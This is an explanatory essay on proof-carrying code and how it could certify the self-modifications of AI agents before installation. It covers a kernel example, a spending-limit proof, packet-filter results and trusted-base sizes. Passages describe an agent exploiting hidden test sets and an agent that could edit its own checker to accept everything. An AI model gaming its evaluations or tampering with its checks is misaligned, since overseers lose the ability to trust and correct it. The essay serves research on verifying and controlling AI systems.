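# Proof-carrying code as a model for certifying the modifications of self-improving agents

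## Untrusted code, machine-checked proofs and agents that change themselves

Proof-carrying code (PCC) is a method for running programs from untrusted sources. The producer writes the program and delivers it with a formal proof that the program obeys rules the consumer has published. The consumer runs the program only after checking the proof. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed the method for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An AI agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, can also be a producer. Some of the code that agents now write changes the agents themselves, and somebody has to decide whether to install those changes.

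### An operating system and a stranger's code

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the machine's memory. Ordinary programs run outside it and have to call it for services, which takes time, so it can be faster to let a user's program run some of its own code inside the kernel. Code that runs there can overwrite anything in memory, including the data of other users and of the kernel itself.

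Necula and Lee work through a small example, which they admit is somewhat contrived. A kernel keeps a table of data about its users' processes. Each entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user may install code that works on that user's own entry, and the kernel starts this code with the entry's address in register r0. The code may not touch any other entry. It may read the tag but not change it, and it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. It must also leave alone certain registers that the kernel needs afterwards.

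Here the kernel is the consumer, the user's program is the producer, and the rules are the safety policy. The kernel could check every memory access while the code runs, but each check would slow the code down. Under PCC, the producer must instead prove before the first run that the code will never break the rules.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

English is too loose for a machine to check anything against. A formal specification is a statement of what a program should do, in a language whose grammar and meaning are exact, usually some form of logic. In slightly simplified notation, the rule about the data word becomes:

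contents(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8)

If the word at address r0 is not zero, the code may write to the data word eight bytes after it. A safety policy is a limited specification. It doesn't cover what the user wants to do with the data, so a program that fills the data word with garbage still satisfies it.

In *Formal Proof*, the mathematician Thomas Hales defines a formal proof as one in which every logical inference is traced back to the axioms, with no step left to intuition. Mathematicians normally skip routine steps and rely on the reader to fill them in. The set of permitted steps can be very small. HOL Light, a system for doing proofs on a computer, has three axioms and ten rules of inference, one of which is just that a = b and b = c imply a = c.

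For example, the user's code might read the tag in the kernel's table, stop if the tag is zero, and otherwise write to the data word. When the code reaches the write instruction, it has passed the test, so contents(r0) ≠ 0 holds. Under the policy, if contents(r0) ≠ 0, then writable(r0 + 8). A standard rule of logic, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", then gives writable(r0 + 8), so the write is safe. Without the test, the producer can't establish that the tag is nonzero, and nothing in the policy replaces that fact, so the producer has no proof to send.

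A proof checker goes through a derivation of this sort line by line, testing whether each line is an axiom, a stated assumption or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. This only requires comparing patterns of symbols, so a program can do it without understanding what the proof is for. Nobody would want to do it by hand. Hales reports a calculation that defining the number 1 in full, in the primitive symbols of one well-known foundation for mathematics, would take over 4 trillion symbols. More practical systems need far fewer, but all except trivial proofs still involve so many inferences that a computer has to make sure none is missing. The part of the program that everyone relies on can still be short. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the core of HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines, few enough for people to check by hand.

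Finding a proof differs from checking one because it requires search. At each step many rules apply to many earlier lines, and most of the combinations don't lead to a proof. Necula and Lee generated proofs automatically for their own experiments, but they named the automation of proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, compared the two tasks to looking for a needle in a haystack and recognising the needle once it has been found. He said 300 lines of Python would be enough for a checker. The comparison is a good one, but it isn't a universal rule. The complexity-theory paper *Computationally Sound Proofs* claims the advantage for checking only in "many natural cases", and a proof can be so long that even reading it takes a lot of computation.

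This difference in difficulty makes PCC attractive to a consumer, because the producer does the hard part. An accepted proof establishes its conclusion however the producer found it, a point *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes about AI agents in particular. The consumer therefore need not care whether the proof came from a careful engineer or from a language model after ten thousand attempts.

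### What a self-improving agent can modify

A self-improving agent proposes changes to itself and then runs in its modified form. The changes fall into three classes: program code, the checker or the logic the agent reasons in, and learned weights.

Program code, the class closest to the kernel's situation, includes the agent's tools and its harness, the software around the model that turns the model's requests into actions and feeds back the results. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness. A protected core scores the agent's solutions in a separate environment and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's own files. The system relies on measurement against test data that the agent cannot see, not on proof. *Infinity Machine* reports that two of these hidden test sets were exploitable for a full iteration before the developers fixed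 them. An agent under pressure to score well will tend to find such gaps, which is one reason to want a stronger guarantee than a score provides.

Changes to the checker need a class of their own, because any guarantee about other changes depends on the checker. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and rewrite their own workflow from one generation to the next. The agents can change how they search for proofs but not Lean or the surrounding runtime, so only Lean's check determines whether they have solved a problem. If they could also edit the checker, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to make it accept everything. The same difficulty arises in a subtler form when an agent uses formal proofs in its own decisions. It might have good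 reasons to replace its axioms with stronger ones, but it would then need grounds for trusting the new axioms.

Learned weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to its input. A large language model has billions of them. An agent changes them by training the model further, with data or a procedure it has chosen. The arithmetic that uses the weights is exact, but no part of it corresponds in any obvious way to a rule such as "do not change the tag". A single change can also belong to two classes. A new training script is program code, and proving that it stays within its memory and budget may be quite feasible, but its effect on the model's behaviour depends on the weights it produces.

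AI models already change program code routinely. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it counts lines that reached production and that the company could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leadership has publicly estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers the whole codebase, so it does not measure how much Claude wrote of the software that trains or runs it. People still choose most of the goals, and Anthropic writes that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without them.

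One of the company's regular tests comes closer to self-modification in the narrow sense. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The correctness checks are tests that only sample the program's behaviour, whereas a proof would cover every run that the specification describes.

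At Anthropic, engineers and an automated Claude reviewer check machine-written code before it goes into production. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible, which is useful but leaves most of them undetected. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra code, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

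### A proof checker before installation

The proposal is to treat the agent as the producer and to check a proof before installing each modification. The consumer, which may be the developers or a part of the system that the agent cannot alter, publishes a safety policy. The agent submits a modification with a proof that the modified system will obey the policy. A proof checker tests the proof, and the acceptance check installs the modification only if the proof is valid. This does not require anyone to judge the agent's motives. A more capable agent may find proofs that a weaker one could not, but the checker holds its proofs to the same standard. The acceptance check also refuses harmless modifications for which the agent cannot find a proof, and there may be a great many of these.

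*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime in which a change that breaks a proved property does not build, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* would have an agent attach a proof to each tool call. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes much further and argues that building AI to provably satisfy human-specified requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. The kernel's table does not support so strong a claim. The untrusted code there was small and the policy fitted in a few lines. Accepting the code also left the kernel unchanged, whereas an agent's modification may alter the system that has to check the next modification.

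Researchers had raised this problem before such agents were in use. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) ask about verifying systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". The article, first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It does not mention proof-carrying code. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use "verification" to mean methods that give high confidence that a system will satisfy a set of formal constraints. Their example of success is again an operating-system kernel, seL4, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations.

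They did not expect the same tools to carry over easily. They write that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot use formal methods in the obvious way to gain assurance about a similar system without becoming inconsistent. The obstacle comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that no consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. It directly affects an agent trying to certify a successor with the same powers of reasoning, and the article leaves open whether it can be overcome. Learning raises a separate difficulty, because the statistical guarantees then available held mostly under unrealistic assumptions and still needed prohibitively large samples to be meaningful.

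Russell and his co-authors also explain that a verification theorem for an agent has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Even if the theorem is true, the agent can still do harm, because the assumptions φ may be false of the real world or the requirements ψ may fail to capture what people wanted. In their example of a bad requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. No one can verify the specification itself, since "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to verify it against.

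For an agent's modifications, ψ is the safety policy and φ includes all the proof's assumptions about the machine and the world around it. What could a proof checker enforce on such modifications, and what could no proof of this kind cover?

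## How proof-carrying code works

Before a consumer can check a proof, it needs to know which formula the proof should establish. In proof-carrying code, a procedure the consumer controls computes that formula from the untrusted program, and the producer then has to prove it.

### From a policy to a formula

Necula and Lee divide a safety policy into three parts. The precondition is what the consumer guarantees when it starts the code. In the kernel example, one guarantee is that register r0 holds the address of the user's own table entry. The proof rules are the axioms and inference steps that a proof may use. The third part is a verification-condition generator, a program that reads the untrusted code and produces a logical formula, the verification condition. If this formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The consumer can also add a postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes.

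To work out what the formula should contain, Necula and Lee imagine a modified version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. It runs the same instructions as the real one, but before each read or write it checks whether the policy allows the access. If not, the machine gets stuck, meaning it has no next step. According to their safety theorem, if the verification condition has a proof, a program that starts in a state satisfying the precondition never gets stuck, and if it finishes, the postcondition holds. The real Alpha makes none of these checks, but it runs such a program in the same way because every check would have succeeded.

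The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards, using a technique that Robert Floyd published in 1967. For each instruction, it computes what must be true just before that instruction if the rest of the program is to be safe:

- Before a return instruction, the postcondition must hold.
- Before an assignment r := e, the condition for the next instruction must hold with e written in place of r.
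- Before a write to address a, the policy must allow writing to a, and the condition for the next instruction must hold for the changed memory. Reads have a similar rule.
- Before a conditional jump, the condition at the target must hold if the program jumps, and the condition for the next instruction must hold if it doesn't.

The rule for assignments is the least obvious. If r ≤ 10 has to hold after r := s + 1, then s + 1 ≤ 10 has to hold before it. When the generator reaches the first instruction, it combines the result with the precondition:

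for all starting values: precondition ⇒ condition before the first instruction

This procedure would never finish on a program with a loop, because the generator would go round the loop forever. The producer therefore attaches an invariant to each loop, a condition that holds whenever the program reaches the start of the loop. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) works through a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop's invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The generator cuts the program at the invariants and treats each loop-free piece separately. The producer has to prove that the invariant holds when the program first enters the loop, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

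The invariants come from the same untrusted source as the code, but this is safe because if an invariant is false, or true but too weak, the proof fails and the consumer rejects the code. In a textbook chapter also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula compares the invariants to the hypothesis in a proof by induction, which can be assumed for one step only because it must be proved again for the next.

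### A spending limit in a one-byte counter

Suppose an agent may spend at most 100 units in total, and it proposes a new payment routine for itself. A one-byte counter called spent holds the total so far. The counter can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a larger sum wraps around to its remainder after division by 256. Below, ⊕ and ⊖ stand for this one-byte addition and subtraction, while + and − have their usual meaning. Necula and Lee model the Alpha processor's 64-bit arithmetic in the same way.

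The agent's first version handles a payment of x units like this:

```
1  r := spent ⊕ x
2  if r > 100, go to 5
3  pay x
4  spent := r
5  return
```

The routine computes the new total and skips the payment if the total exceeds 100, but the addition can overflow. If spent = 90 and x = 200, the true sum is 290, which a single byte stores as 290 − 256 = 34. The routine then pays out 200 units and records a total of 34.

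A useful policy has to refer to the money that has actually left the account. Call this amount total. It exists only in the logic, where the verification-condition generator keeps track of it. Necula uses a similar device, an imaginary register that records which services a program has called. The precondition, for values of spent and x between 0 and 255, is:

spent = total ∧ total ≤ 100

The symbol ∧ means "and". The postcondition is the same formula. The policy allows the instruction "pay x" only if total + x ≤ 100, and the instruction raises total by x. If the policy required only that spent ≤ 100 at the end, the faulty routine would satisfy it, because 34 is below 100.

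For the path on which the first version makes the payment, the generator produces this condition:

for all spent, x and total: spent = total ∧ total ≤ 100 ∧ spent ⊕ x ≤ 100 ⇒ total + x ≤ 100 ∧ spent ⊕ x = total + x

With spent = total = 90 and x = 200, everything to the left of the arrow is true, since 34 ≤ 100, but the right side, 290 ≤ 100, is false. This one case makes the whole formula false. Sound proof rules never prove a false formula, so there is no proof for the agent to find.

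The repaired version compares the payment with the remaining allowance:

```
1  r := 100 ⊖ spent
2  if x > r, go to 5
3  pay x
4  spent := spent ⊕ x
5  return
```

Its full verification condition is:

for all spent, x and total: spent = total ∧ total ≤ 100 ⇒

(x > 100 ⊖ spent ⇒ spent = total ∧ total ≤ 100)

∧ (x ≤ 100 ⊖ spent ⇒ total + x ≤ 100 ∧ spent ⊕ x = total + x)

The first bracket covers a refused payment. Nothing has changed in that case, so its conclusion just repeats the precondition. The second bracket covers a payment that goes ahead, and its proof runs as follows:

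1. The precondition gives spent = total and total ≤ 100.
2. Therefore spent ≤ 100.
3. Since spent lies between 0 and 100, so does 100 − spent. The subtraction does not wrap, and 100 ⊖ spent = 100 − spent.
4. On this path, the test gives x ≤ 100 ⊖ spent.
5. From lines 3 and 4, x ≤ 100 − spent.
6. Adding spent to both sides gives spent + x ≤ 100.
7. Since spent = total, line 6 gives total + x ≤ 100, which is the first half of the conclusion.
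8. Line 6 also shows that spent + x fits into one byte. Therefore spent ⊕ x = spent + x = total + x, which is the second half.

Line 2 matters because if the counter could hold 120, then 100 ⊖ 120 would wrap to 236, and the routine would accept a payment of 200. The precondition rules this out, and it holds again each time the routine finishes. It is therefore an invariant across payments, so one proof covers any number of them, provided no other code changes the counter or spends money in between.

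### Proofs as typed expressions

The producer has to send this proof in a form that a small program can check. Necula and Lee use the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a language for describing logics and the proofs in them. LF turns proof checking into type checking. An expression's type is the kind of value it has, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and a type checker rejects a program that multiplies a number by a piece of text.

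In LF, every formula F has its own type, which can be written proof(F). An expression has this type only if it represents a valid proof of F. Each proof rule becomes a function with a fixed type. For example, the rule that derives Q from "if P then Q" and P takes expressions of types proof(P ⇒ Q) and proof(P) and returns one of type proof(Q).

Line 3 of the spending proof is an example. Let P be "spent ≤ 100" and let Q be "100 ⊖ spent = 100 − spent". A rule of one-byte arithmetic supplies a proof of P ⇒ Q, line 2 supplies a proof of P, and the function combines them into a proof of Q. If the producer used "spent ≤ 255" in place of line 2, the second input would have the wrong type, and the checker would report an error, as it would for a number multiplied by a name.

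Proofs often make temporary assumptions. For example, to prove P ⇒ Q, one assumes P and derives Q, but may not use that assumption afterwards. LF represents such a proof as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The assumption is the function's input, which has no meaning outside the function, so ordinary type checking catches any misuse of it.

The type checker in the 1996 system was about five pages of C code. It received the proof rules as data, so a consumer could change its policy without changing the checker. Necula used the same checker for packet filters and for assembly-language extensions to programs written in ML, a high-level language. Proofs in plain LF are bulky because they repeat parts of the formula being proved. In Necula's example, the formula F ⇒ (F ∧ F) contains F three times, and its LF proof contains F six times. For longer formulas, the repetition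 can grow with the square of their length. A later version omits most of the copies, and the checker fills them in from the verification condition as it checks the proof.

### Validation and tampering

The consumer receives the machine code, the invariants and the proof together. It runs its own verification-condition generator on the code, then type-checks the proof against the resulting formula. The consumer generates the formula itself because the producer could otherwise send a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 = 1.

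If the check succeeds, the consumer installs the code and can run it any number of times without checking it again. The test "if x > r" still runs with each payment because it is part of the routine.

The same procedure protects the consumer if someone alters the package in transit. Suppose an attacker changes the 100 in line 1 of the repaired routine to 200. The consumer's generator then produces a different formula, which the old proof doesn't match, so the consumer rejects the package. The attacker can't supply a valid new proof, because the new formula is false. Lowering the limit to 50 is also unsafe. With spent = 60, the subtraction 50 ⊖ 60 wraps to 246, and a payment of 200 passes the test. This formula is false too, so the consumer would reject the change even if everyone involved believed it was an improvement.

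Some alterations pass the consumer's check. Necula and Lee mention changes to the order of instructions or the choice of registers, which often leave the verification condition unchanged, so the old proof still applies. An attacker might also replace both the code and the proof with a different valid pair, or replace only the proof with another valid proof of the same condition. The safety guarantee holds in all of these cases, because it requires only that the consumer have a valid proof of the verification condition for the code it is about to run.

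Necula and Lee call their packages "completely tamper-proof", but this applies only to compliance with the safety policy. An attacker could substitute a routine that refuses every payment, and the consumer would accept it because it never changes spent or total.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters. A packet filter is a small routine that checks whether each packet of data arriving from a network should go to a particular application. Operating systems run these filters inside the kernel to avoid passing unwanted packets to the application.

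The policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area and to write only to the scratch area. It also required the filter to leave reserved registers alone and to jump only forwards, which ensures that it finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions:

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Validation time (ms) |
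|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and Necula and Lee put the time to check one at 1 to 3 milliseconds. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help, thousands of times longer than checking it. Sometimes the prover got stuck until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic.

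They compared the filters with three other ways of running untrusted code. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) interprets filters in a restricted language and checks memory accesses as they happen. Software fault isolation (SFI) inserts checks into machine code. The third method was to write the filters in the safe subset of the programming language Modula-3, which excludes illegal memory accesses. On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network, the PCC filters ran about ten times as fast as BPF and about 25% faster than SFI. According to Necula, they ran twice as fast as the Modula-3 filters.

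Part of this advantage came from facts that a proof could use but a compiler could not. For example, the precondition stated that every Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long, so a proof could show that reading near the start of a packet is always safe. Modula-3's types could not express this, so the compiled filters still checked the bounds.

PCC spends time on validation that the other methods mostly avoid. For the fourth filter, PCC's total time, including validation, fell below BPF's after 1,200 packets, Modula-3's after 10,500 and SFI's after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so PCC overtook even SFI in less than half a minute.

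These results show that the method worked, and was fast, on four short programs without loops. Necula and Lee wrote the filters for all the methods themselves, and their SFI version followed a slightly looser policy that let it read past the end of a packet. They also certified one routine with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum that ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version. Validation took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Proof size was another concern, because a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially where many conditional jumps follow one another. Extra invariants between the jumps can limit this growth.

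### Compilers that produce proofs

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, already has a good deal of information about the program. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes a compiler, Touchstone, that uses this information to generate invariants. Touchstone translates a type-safe subset of C, whose rules prevent a program from reading past the end of an array or treating an arbitrary number as a memory address. When Touchstone translates a loop, it records the type of value in each register the loop uses, which is the only invariant the loop needs for a policy of type safety. A second program, the certifier, then generates the verification condition and either proves it or reports a possible violation.

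Touchstone is a certifying compiler, so it produces a proof with each program it compiles. A certified compiler, such as the C compiler CompCert, instead has a single proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it translates. This is a stronger property than the one Touchstone's proofs establish. If a bug made Touchstone subtract two numbers instead of adding them, the output could still be type-safe and pass the check. However, Necula and Lee report that the vast majority of the compiler bugs they encountered led to unsafe code in at least one test case.

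The certifying approach is easier to maintain when the compiler keeps changing. The developers of a certified compiler have to revise its proof after even a small modification, whereas most changes to Touchstone require no change to the certifier. Only the verification-condition generator and the proof checker need to be correct. If an agent proposed a faster compiler for its own tools, the consumer could keep checking the compiled code without verifying the new compiler. For many programs, Touchstone's output ran as fast as that of two standard C compilers or came within 15% of their speed.

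Typed assembly language does not need a separate proof. The compiler adds types to the machine code, for example a note that register r1 holds a list of integers whenever the program reaches a certain point. A type checker then tests whether each instruction fits the types of the registers it uses. This is simpler than full PCC, but it can establish only what the types can express, and ordinary types for integers and lists cannot express that total + x is at most 100. The checker also needs to recognise some sequences of instructions as single operations, which gives the compiler less freedom to rearrange those instructions. Necula mentions memory allocation and array access as examples.

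Language models can also do part of the producer's work. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, asked GPT-4 for a function that adds a file name to a fixed directory path. A name containing two dots in the right place can lead out of the directory and expose other files. GPT-4's Python version had no protection against this. The researchers then asked for the function in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, and gave the model the conditions that each file operation requires. Its first attempt passed the verifier and cost about 11 cents.

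This was a single task, and Kamran and colleagues translated the safety properties into formal conditions by hand. GPT-4 also satisfied the policy by giving its own function a precondition that excludes dangerous names, so the caller must ensure that the name is safe. A contradictory precondition would have made any claim about the function provable, and the researchers checked separately that GPT-4's precondition was not contradictory. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the consumer writes the precondition for the code it calls, so a producer cannot satisfy the policy by adding its own.

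### Signatures, sandboxes, monitors and action certificates

Several techniques more common than PCC also help people decide whether to run untrusted code. They provide different guarantees, and a consumer can combine them with PCC.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. It is quick to produce and check, and it works for code of any size. It would also expose the attacker who replaced the payment routine with one that refuses everything. But Necula and Lee point out that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, and Necula adds that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. When an agent signs its own modification, the signature only confirms where the modification came from, which the consumer probably knew already. If a human reviewer signs it, how strongly the signature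 supports the modification's safety depends on how good the review was.

Sandboxing limits what a program can reach while it runs, for example to one region of memory or one set of files. The limits hold whatever the program does, and nobody has to prove anything about the program. But a sandbox would not stop the faulty payment routine from overspending, because the routine needs access to the payment system to do its job. SFI, one way of building a sandbox, protects only memory, and its checks can slow a program down by as much as 20% if they cover reads as well as writes.

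A code producer can also combine sandboxing with PCC. Necula and Lee took packet filters with SFI checks inserted and proved that the code obeyed a memory-safety policy. Whenever a direct proof is too hard, the producer can add a run-time check and prove that the check is sufficient. The test in the repaired payment routine is such a check.

Run-time monitoring comes closer to what PCC does, because a monitor can enforce a specific rule. A monitor between the agent and the payment system could keep its own total and block any payment that would take the total past 100. It would stop the faulty routine without any proof, and it would also work for a routine too complicated to verify. However, a monitor acts only when a violation is about to happen, and by then the agent may have booked a flight and have no money left for the hotel. A proof establishes before installation that the routine will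 stay within the limit.

Necula claims that PCC could in principle enforce any safety policy that an interpreter could enforce with run-time checks. For example, a policy might forbid a program from sending data over the network after it has read a local file. A monitor enforces this rule by recording whether a read has taken place. Under PCC, the producer proves that no path through the program leads from a read to a send. In practice, a program may obey the rule and still be too hard to prove safe. Some other guarantees are much easier to give in advance. A monitor can stop a routine that runs for too long, but it can't guarantee beforehand that the routine will finish in time. *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, by Gilmore and Prowse, describes a system in which programs arrive with proofs of how much of a resource they can consume, and the recipient compares these bounds with its own policy before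 running them.

Cryptographic certificates apply the idea of PCC to single actions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to an action to show that it satisfies a formal policy. The method translates the policy into polynomials that equal zero when a condition holds and are positive when it fails. For example, the condition that the new total equals the old total plus the payment becomes (new − old − payment)², which is zero only if the sum is correct. Adding two such polynomials requires both conditions at once, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero. The receiving system can check the proof without repeating the agent's computation, and the agent can keep some of the underlying data private.

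The agent can be a black box, which is an advantage over PCC. A certificate for a payment of 10 units requires no knowledge of the program or model that chose the payment. Each payment needs its own certificate, however, whereas the proof of the repaired routine covers every payment the routine will make. The guarantee also rests on cryptographic assumptions and allows for a small probability of error. Gabbay stresses that a valid certificate does not show that the policy was sensible or that its translation into polynomials was free of bugs. His paper sets out the mathematics and an outline of the certificate, and he lists the resources needed to produce the proofs among the open questions.

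## What the consumer must trust

The proof shows that the repaired payment routine's verification condition is true. To conclude that the agent will never spend more than 100 units, the consumer must also trust that the generator produced the right formula, that the proof rules are sound, and that the processor adds one-byte numbers as the policy describes. Assumptions like these make up the trusted base. The consumer doesn't have to trust the producer's compiler, theorem prover or loop invariants, because the consumer's check catches any mistake in them that would break the policy.

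### What an error in each part would let through

If the policy mistakenly fails to forbid something, code that does it can still come with a valid proof. For example, a policy that limited only the counter would accept the faulty payment routine. The proof also no longer applies if its precondition is false, for example because another program has reset the counter. No proof checker can establish whether the policy captures what people wanted.

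The semantics of the machine is a formal description of what each instruction does. If it described one-byte addition as ordinary addition, the test r ≤ 100 in the faulty routine would imply total + x ≤ 100, and the producer could prove the routine safe. On the real processor, the sum would still wrap around and the routine would make the payment.

In Necula and Lee's design, the verification-condition generator has rules that describe what each instruction does. If it ignored one branch of a conditional jump, the formula to be proved would omit that branch, and the producer could put any code there. Appel (2001) reports in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator that Cedilla Systems built had 23,000 lines of C. He points out that if the generator has a bug, the producer proves the wrong formula and the consumer checks that proof.

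An unsound proof rule can do more damage. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so one bad rule may be enough to prove any program safe. Such a rule can look reasonable. Suppose a PCC system for an object-oriented language lets code take a method from one object and run it on another whenever the program declares both as shapes. If the first is a circle and the second a square, the circle's method will try to read a radius where the square stores something else, or past the end of the square's memory.

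Even if the rules are sound, the checker may apply them wrongly or skip a step. It also reads untrusted data, so it can have the same vulnerabilities as other programs that do. For example, a malformed proof could make it write past the end of an array and corrupt the consumer's memory before the check finishes.

The consumer must trust the compiler that translates the checker, because it can introduce errors that aren't in the checker's source code. If the proof is about a modification's source code, the consumer must also trust the compiler that translates the modification. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as described, so it doesn't cover a design fault in the chip or a memory cell that changes value by accident.

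Errors that make the consumer too strict do not threaten safety. Appel's description of the Sparc processor covers only part of its instruction set, and the policy treats all other instructions as illegal. This is inconvenient for compiler writers who want to use them, but it cannot let unsafe code through.

### Foundational proof-carrying code

Appel compared finding the smallest trusted base to finding the fewest axioms that prove a theorem. His design, foundational proof-carrying code, has no verification-condition generator and no built-in typing rules. The proof starts from a few arithmetic axioms and higher-order logic, which allows general statements about functions and properties as well as numbers.

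The consumer describes the processor as a relation between one state and the next. A state consists of the registers r and the memory m. An instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the result in register 1 leads from (r, m) to (r′, m′) if:

r′(1) = r(2) + r(3) ∧ r′(i) = r(i) for every other register i ∧ m′ = m

This simplified version uses ordinary addition, whereas a description of a real processor has to use addition that wraps around. As on Necula and Lee's imaginary machine, an instruction that breaks the policy has no next state. A program is safe if it can never get stuck:

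safe(s) ≡ every state reachable from s has a next state

In Necula and Lee's design, people had to prove, outside the system, that code is safe if its verification condition is true. In Appel's design, the producer directly proves the safety of the machine code, which appears in the theorem as a list of numbers.

Typing rules can still help the producer find this proof, but they become lemmas that the producer must prove. Appel defines a type as a set of values, where a value combines a memory with an address in it. One typing rule is that if address x holds a pair, the first component is at x and the second at x + 1. In earlier systems the consumer had to accept such rules, whereas here the producer derives them from the definitions of memory and pairs. The producer could not derive the rule about shapes, because it is false. A producer can also introduce a new type system without the consumer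 having to change anything.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a checker on this plan and counted every line that a consumer has to trust, leaving out blank lines and comments:

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| Axioms and definitions of the logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Encoding of Sparc instructions | 460 |
| Effects of Sparc instructions | 1,005 |
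| Safety policy | 105 |
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| Total | 2,668 |

The trusted base of SpecialJ, a PCC system for Java that used the older design, had 36,000 lines, more than thirteen times as many. Conventional systems for running Java programs had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines. To keep the checker small, Appel and his co-authors used no library functions and only two operating-system calls, one to read the program and proof and the other to quit. More than half of the C code is a parser for the axioms and definitions. They considered leaving the parser out, but people would then have had to read the same material as a graph with 22,270 nodes.

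Appel and colleagues also cite an estimate that early web browsers with Java support had one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a trusted base of 36,000 lines would contain twelve such bugs, and one of 2,668 lines would contain about one. This is only a rough guide, since the estimate comes from very different software. It is also of little use for judging the specification, which makes up 70% of the smaller base, because a bug-free checker can still check the wrong theorem if the specification is wrong.

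This design makes proofs longer. A sample collection of lemmas for Sparc programs filled 287,285 lines, and the checker took 9.4 seconds to type-check it on a PC of the time. Appel and colleagues planned to check the lemmas once and let later proofs refer to them. A preliminary version did this with 366 more lines of C.

They did not try to prove their checker sound. Another checker would have had to check that proof, and they believed this would require a larger trusted base than the one they already had. They acknowledged that such a proof would give people more reason to trust the smaller base.

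### Proof checking in the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel through a system called eBPF. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it and rejects it unless the analysis shows it is safe. The verifier does this without a proof from the user, and it rejects many safe programs because its analysis is imprecise.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first piece takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and takes up at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends by position u + (800 − u) = 800. The verifier records only that the second piece's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

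Hao Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of patches proposed for the kernel, introduced the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) to deal with such cases. When the verifier can't establish that an operation is safe, it writes down the condition for something to go wrong. In the example, this is:

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 ∧ u + (800 − u) > 800

The kernel sends this formula to an external program, which runs a solver. The solver is a large program that searches for proofs of logical formulas, and here it returns a proof that no value of u satisfies the formula. If the kernel's checker accepts the proof, the verifier continues. In this example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

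The aim was to accept more safe programs without adding a solver to the kernel. Sun puts such solvers at over 500,000 lines and the checker at about 5,000. With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check.

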